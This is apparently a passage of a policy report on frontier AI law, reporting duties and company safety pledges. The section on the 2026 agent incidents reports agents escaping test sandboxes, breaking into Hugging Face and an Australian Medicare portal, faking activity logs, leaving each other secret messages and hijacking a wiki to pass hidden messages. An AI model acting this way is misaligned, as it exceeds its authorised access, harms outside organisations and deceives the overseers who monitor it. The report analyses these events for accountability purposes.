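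The legislature seems to have understood this. It acknowledged in its findings that major developers had already made publishing a framework a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. It added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The statute extended an existing norm to companies that were following it badly.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian text. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Illinois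 has taken up the subject in SB 315. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers.

| Law and group covered | Training computation | Other condition | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Can generate language | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
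| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Commission can designate others | Same | Same |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | None | None set | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

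A developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has the full set of duties in Europe but none under these American statutes, regardless of what the model can do.

### What would an auditor check?

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, both about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

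Financial audits work because there are accounting standards. Two auditors may disagree about a company's books, but they know what to check, and a court can later decide whether a competent auditor would have noticed a fraud. An AI auditor can similarly check whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires a test before release, the auditor can check whether the developer ran it. But the profession has no settled method for judging whether the test was any good or whether the model is safe enough to release.

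The history of SB 813 reflects this difficulty. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let private bodies certify models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write audit standards, some for minimum legal compliance and others for best practice.

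Both ideas were dropped before the bill became law. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Auditors who apply for designation must propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If a developer does and is later sued, the audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

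If audits had been compulsory in 2026, developers could have satisfied the law by hiring the least demanding auditor, because there was no agreement on what a competent audit checks. SB 813 lets the audited company pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and forbids making the payment depend on the result, but the company can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Outsiders could recognise a lenient audit only if there were a shared standard to compare it with.

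An audit law depends on a consensus among professionals, but it can also help produce one. Competing developers have little reason to write a common standard on their own, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying, but California has given them a reason and a deadline.

### Washington and the states

The federal government could void all these state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also exclude the states from a whole subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

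Congress has not used its power to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then tried to curb state laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal regulation.

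None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on its own. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group says the new law removes important safety and testing requirements.

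A bill in the House of Representatives has a better legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

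The November midterm elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that federal law would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum. It would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. She also wants to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties asked Congress on 22 November to leave the states room to protect consumers, workers and children, but accepted that the federal government should oversee national and international risks.

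A federal floor is therefore more likely than it was, but still far from certain. The Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto, so they need either the president's signature or many Republican votes. The technology industry would also be unhappy with a floor, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard and says that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. Courts would also have to decide when a state law is "more protective", which would be difficult if a state demanded fewer documents but tougher tests than the federal law.

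### What the laws have changed

Some changes in company conduct are clearly due to these laws. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, says they had to prepare documentation and appoint a representative, which a foreign developer would be unlikely to do otherwise. The Act also requires summaries of training data, which the industry had become secretive about. OpenAI, for example, disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's training data in 2023. Anthropic published a compliance framework written specifically for California's SB 53 shortly before the statute took effect. The twelve safety frameworks of 2025 are harder to credit to the law, because many of the companies had started work on theirs before any statute required it.

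These are changes in what companies write down and disclose. Regulators, courts and employees can hold a developer to what it has written, but the changes are not evidence that any developer has delayed a release or trained a model differently because of a statute. It may be too early for such evidence, since the Commission has been able to issue fines only since August and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

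Defenders of binding law can reasonably say that its gaps so far are faults of drafting and resources, which ordinary legal work could fix. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, and only the governor's veto stopped it. If SB 53 used the EU's formula, the maximum penalty for the developer with a $50 billion turnover would rise from $1 million to $1.5 billion. If the AI Office had enough staff to raise the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected fine in the earlier example would rise from $0.75 billion to $1.35 billion without any change in the law. Legislators could also amend the EU Act so that its duties clearly cover models under test.

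The defence is convincing for penalties, staffing and coverage, but less so for audits and capability thresholds, which first need better methods of measurement. Not all the drafting faults are accidents, either. SB 53 is mild because its stricter predecessor failed, and the Commission has to weigh each fine against the reaction in Washington. Better laws are possible, but the people who would have to pass and enforce them disagree about how much restraint frontier AI needs.

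## The July 2026 agent incidents: what the law required and what companies disclosed

The first serious test of these laws came in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No statute clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, but it told the public a day after finding out. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by August and told the Australian government in September.

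### Two timelines

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help, and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. In a statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and it added findings over the following week. The company published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

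The Medicare case came out more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

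By Australian dates, OpenAI recorded the break-in 54 days after it happened and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company apologised publicly in late September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

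### Whose intent?

Prosecutors would probably investigate a person who did what these agents did. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute considered what would happen if a foreign state had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. He thought it would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

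The Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent, so the case would depend on what somebody at OpenAI intended. Companies can commit crimes, but courts usually look for intent in an employee who was acting for the company. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack, but only inside a closed test. No public evidence shows that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

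Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Act would still require the access itself to be intentional, even if a prosecutor might call OpenAI's conduct reckless, because it mentions recklessness only in relation to the damage that follows a break-in. Australia's Criminal Code similarly requires that a person intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law.

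Legislators could drop the requirement of intent, as they have for some pollution offences, and punish any developer whose agents enter other people's systems. This would make prosecution much easier, but it would also give developers a reason not to search their old records for break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare case through such a search.

### What the victims could claim

Civil law offers more recourse because negligence requires no intent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care to contain its agents, and that the earlier warnings made an escape foreseeable. If a court followed *The T. J. Hooper*, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that other developers test their models the same way.

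Hugging Face would have difficulty showing a loss that negligence law compensates. Courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial harm, where nobody is injured and no property is damaged, and the company's most obvious costs are for investigation and repair. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent. It also excludes claims for the negligent design of software. The Australian government would have even less to claim, since the known harm is mostly the time its staff spent on the response.

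These incidents mattered for safety mainly because of what they revealed about the agents and OpenAI's controls. Damages are meant to compensate for harm, so they put little pressure on companies after a near miss. Reporting duties exist partly for that reason.

### Which reporting duties applied

California's SB 53 was in force in July. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

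In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not meet all of these conditions. They thought catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete their task. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which exempts only tests designed to bring out deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability.

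California officials agreed that the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Sixteen days later, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception, but the office has not publicly changed its position. The order of events suggests a difficulty with the statute, because officials would have needed an investigation to know whether the developer had to file a report.

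The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" was also in force in July. Whether it covers only models on the market is still in dispute. If it does, the Act may not have required OpenAI to report, since the company has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. But the duty may still have applied, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI's statement described only the other model as "pre-release".

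Neither law fits the Medicare case well, because the agent was an unreleased model, it hurt nobody, and the portal was in Australia. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information. Data-breach laws generally work this way because legislators did not expect intruders to report themselves. In this case, the intruder was an agent belonging to a company with detailed records, and the victim had noticed nothing.

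The table shows the deadlines that would have applied if each rule had covered both incidents, counting from 20 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare. The New York deadlines come from the enacted text in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), and those for the European Code of Practice come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

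| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 4 August | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
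| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| *What OpenAI did* | | | *Public statement, 21 July* | *Email to the agency, 10 September* |

Both American statutes shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code also has deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Neither incident met any of these conditions.

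OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack early enough to meet every deadline, but it did so in a post on its website, which is not a report to a regulator. It told Australia 14 to 26 days too late. Meeting these deadlines would not have helped Services Australia much, because the ordinary reports go to an office in California or New York, or to the AI Office in Brussels, and the rules do not require the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agents entered.

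OpenAI has reported at least one incident through the European channel. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported without "undue delay".

California's system is even harder to judge from outside. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

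### The investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without proving intent, because a company can mislead consumers without meaning to. It opened an inquiry in the summer and sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about the incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law that week, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California's attorney general is separately investigating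 the Hugging Face attack. The FTC had announced no findings by the start of December.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. He called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Other senators separately demanded information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail". No public reports indicate that Hawley's inquiry has produced findings.

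The Australian parliament has been more productive. Its committee questioned Kwon in public, and on 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of correspondence after a senator requested them. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

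### What companies did without a legal duty

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI identified itself as the source, invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and told a software vendor about flaws that its models had found. Telling the vendor followed a well-established norm among security researchers, who report flaws privately to the people able to fix them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Some developers also paused part of their work.

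OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would pay for about two days of searching, so the penalty is unlikely to be motivating the company.

The outside review was valuable, but OpenAI limited the review's scope. The reviewers agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards, investigation and response had worked. Fortune says they could examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period was 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when OpenAI had already detected irregular activity. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the report but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

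OpenAI may also have acted quickly in July partly because Hugging Face had already published its account and other people were trying to find out who was behind the attack. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew that anything had happened, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learnt to inform them even with partial information.

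In its email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to a public tip-off address, as a researcher who had noticed a flaw might do. But its agent had already used the flaw to get in and read non-public files. A company in that position ought to contact senior officials directly and at once. There was no settled practice for a developer whose agent had broken into a system. When OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was past time for the industry to agree on reporting standards, although Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

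### Would a stricter reporting law have been enough?

The California and New York legislatures both passed stricter bills than the ones that became law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. New York's RAISE Act was also broader when the legislature first passed it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a definition of "safety incident" that included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, provided that the incident demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

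The Hugging Face attack would probably have met that definition. The Medicare breach is more doubtful, since Kwon's description of it as "not super-sophisticated" seems fair and it is hard to connect with mass casualties. A law that required notice to every affected organisation, whatever the damage, would have covered both. Arnold and Llerena recommend a still wider rule, which would require reports of events that were unexpected or exposed a security failure. They would also cover models that developers use only internally, let regulators refine the rules, and give authorities the power to investigate.

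If such a law had obliged OpenAI to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of finding the break-in, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That is a real improvement, and it suggests that legislators should write the rule. But the break-in would already have been 57 days old, because OpenAI found it only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. A deadline that starts on discovery cannot shorten the time before discovery. It may even lengthen that time, if a developer realises that it doesn't have to report what it hasn't looked for.

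A legislature could therefore require developers to monitor their agents and search their records, and send auditors to check that they do, as SB 1047 would have done once a year. OpenAI's staff had warnings before July, but testing continued. To punish that kind of failure, a regulator would have to specify how closely a competent developer monitors its agents and which warnings should make it stop testing. Developers have not yet agreed on either, so legislators have no established practice to copy.

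## Company safety promises from Seoul in 2024 to the dropped pause pledge of 2026

AI developers have written down their own conditions for stopping work since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first such policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known of these promises, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some of their work that summer.

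### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through the example of the danger that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

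The "if" part names a capability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The "then" part requires two safeguards, because there are two ways to get the advice. Users can "jailbreak" a model, or talk it out of its training to refuse, so the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably resist determined users. Thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and remove the refusals altogether, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not release the model or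 even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests suggested the tripwire was near.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has the capability, since that would involve amateurs building and releasing a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask the model questions about biology and chemistry instead. A poor score is reassuring, but a good one is ambiguous because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when a model comes close to the tripwire.

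People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, because it requires safeguards only once the capability appears. Those who expect it next year would get safeguards then if they are right, while the rule asks little beyond the cost of testing from anyone who thinks it is decades away.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought regulation would have to follow, and probably international coordination. He suggested that in the meantime companies could include an "escape clause" releasing them from their promises if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause makes a promise easier to sign but removes the protection when competition is fiercest.

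### The Seoul promise and its Chinese counterpart

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

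The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore make opposite decisions and both keep the promise. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, although the organisers had approached others. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds some identical language in the two texts and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

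| Point | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, with more by February 2025 | 17 Chinese companies |
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | Think tank and industry alliance linked to the industry ministry |
| Attacking one's own models to find severe risks ("red-teaming") | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes |
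| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Research on risks, and use of AI on global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Mainly unreleased model weights and insider threats | More comprehensive, covering data and critical infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate provision | Specific provision on safety measures |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, and what happens there | Central | No comparable emphasis |

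The two texts agree on work a company can do while it continues to build and sell models, but differ most on when it would have to stop. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese text may still lead to more than its wording implies. The same industry alliance was involved in a pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020. According to Singer, these became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Statutes in California and New York similarly built on the American frameworks.

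### How well companies kept their word

Four major developers agreed at the British summit in November 2023 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked company promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed up to eight promises that the Biden administration first negotiated in 2023, including promises on outside testing and the protection of model weights. The researchers scored each company against a detailed rubric based on the promises, giving credit for what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a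 little over half. On protecting model weights, the companies averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, though it may still have had security measures. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But if they disclose nothing, the public cannot tell whether they are keeping the promise, and neither can a rival that would keep it only if others did.

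The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with such frameworks by early 2026. At least four of the original 16 signatories therefore still had none about a year after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The researchers belong to SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter rules and chose the criteria, so a company might reasonably dispute its score. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent, so even the top scorer could gain 17 percentage points by adopting practices its competitors already used. The Future of Life Institute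 graded eight companies on a broader set of measures in December 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+.

These scores measure what companies disclose and what they write in their frameworks. They don't show whether a company would stop when its own rules required it to, and the company most closely associated with the promise to stop has since withdrawn it.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

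Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. More capable models required a higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

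Anthropic's pause pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This broader exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who believed the pledge was binding.

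Part of the policy worked as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including software that screens requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters because the policy required them. It applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to resist well-resourced states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also replaced its general promise to pause with a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. At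 the time, this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

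Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Even if its competitors were mostly careful, the condition would be hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 90 per cent chance of having contained the risk, the chance that all five had done so would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which is not strong evidence that they had.

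Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it does not commit to a pause.

Two additions partly make up for the lost promise. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including its reasons for going ahead. It must also publish a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and report on its progress. Williams and Freund welcome both, particularly because the risk reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it needs outside review only in narrow circumstances.

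### The reasons and the reply

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-developer game, a developer that keeps a unilateral promise of caution gets 0 against a fast rival and would get 1 by breaking it, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

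Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a result that its own staff could not interpret was not going to persuade them.

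Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from concluding that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

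Karnofsky, who had proposed escape clauses in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. He defends it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expects some people to be upset that Anthropic is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but says the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety promises as worthless. In a second post, he adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic cannot easily answer this complaint by pointing to a footnote, because it benefited from the stronger interpretation of its promises while that interpretation lasted.

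The change may also breach the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. The commitments let companies revise their approach to managing risk if they explain the changes, and Anthropic did so at length. But they contain no exception for competition. A company that releases a model whose risk it considers intolerable, on the grounds that its rivals are no better, breaks its Seoul promise. Anthropic has not said it has done this. Its new policy allows for such a release, and requires its board and an oversight trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision.

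Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. In September, six months after they wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined calls for slower development.

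OpenAI has also changed its limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, its December 2023 framework allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it was already releasing, had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI broke its own rules, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and OpenAI has since rewritten the framework. Still, few readers of the 2023 version would have expected OpenAI to sell a model with that rating.

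### The pauses of 2026

Developers showed more restraint after February 2026, at least in public, which suggests that written promises were not all that restrained them. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that, after finding break-ins by its own models, it had halted outside evaluations of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so even though its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause.

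OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent that was supposed to be offline got limited internet access during training. According to Mint, the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and all tool use by its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

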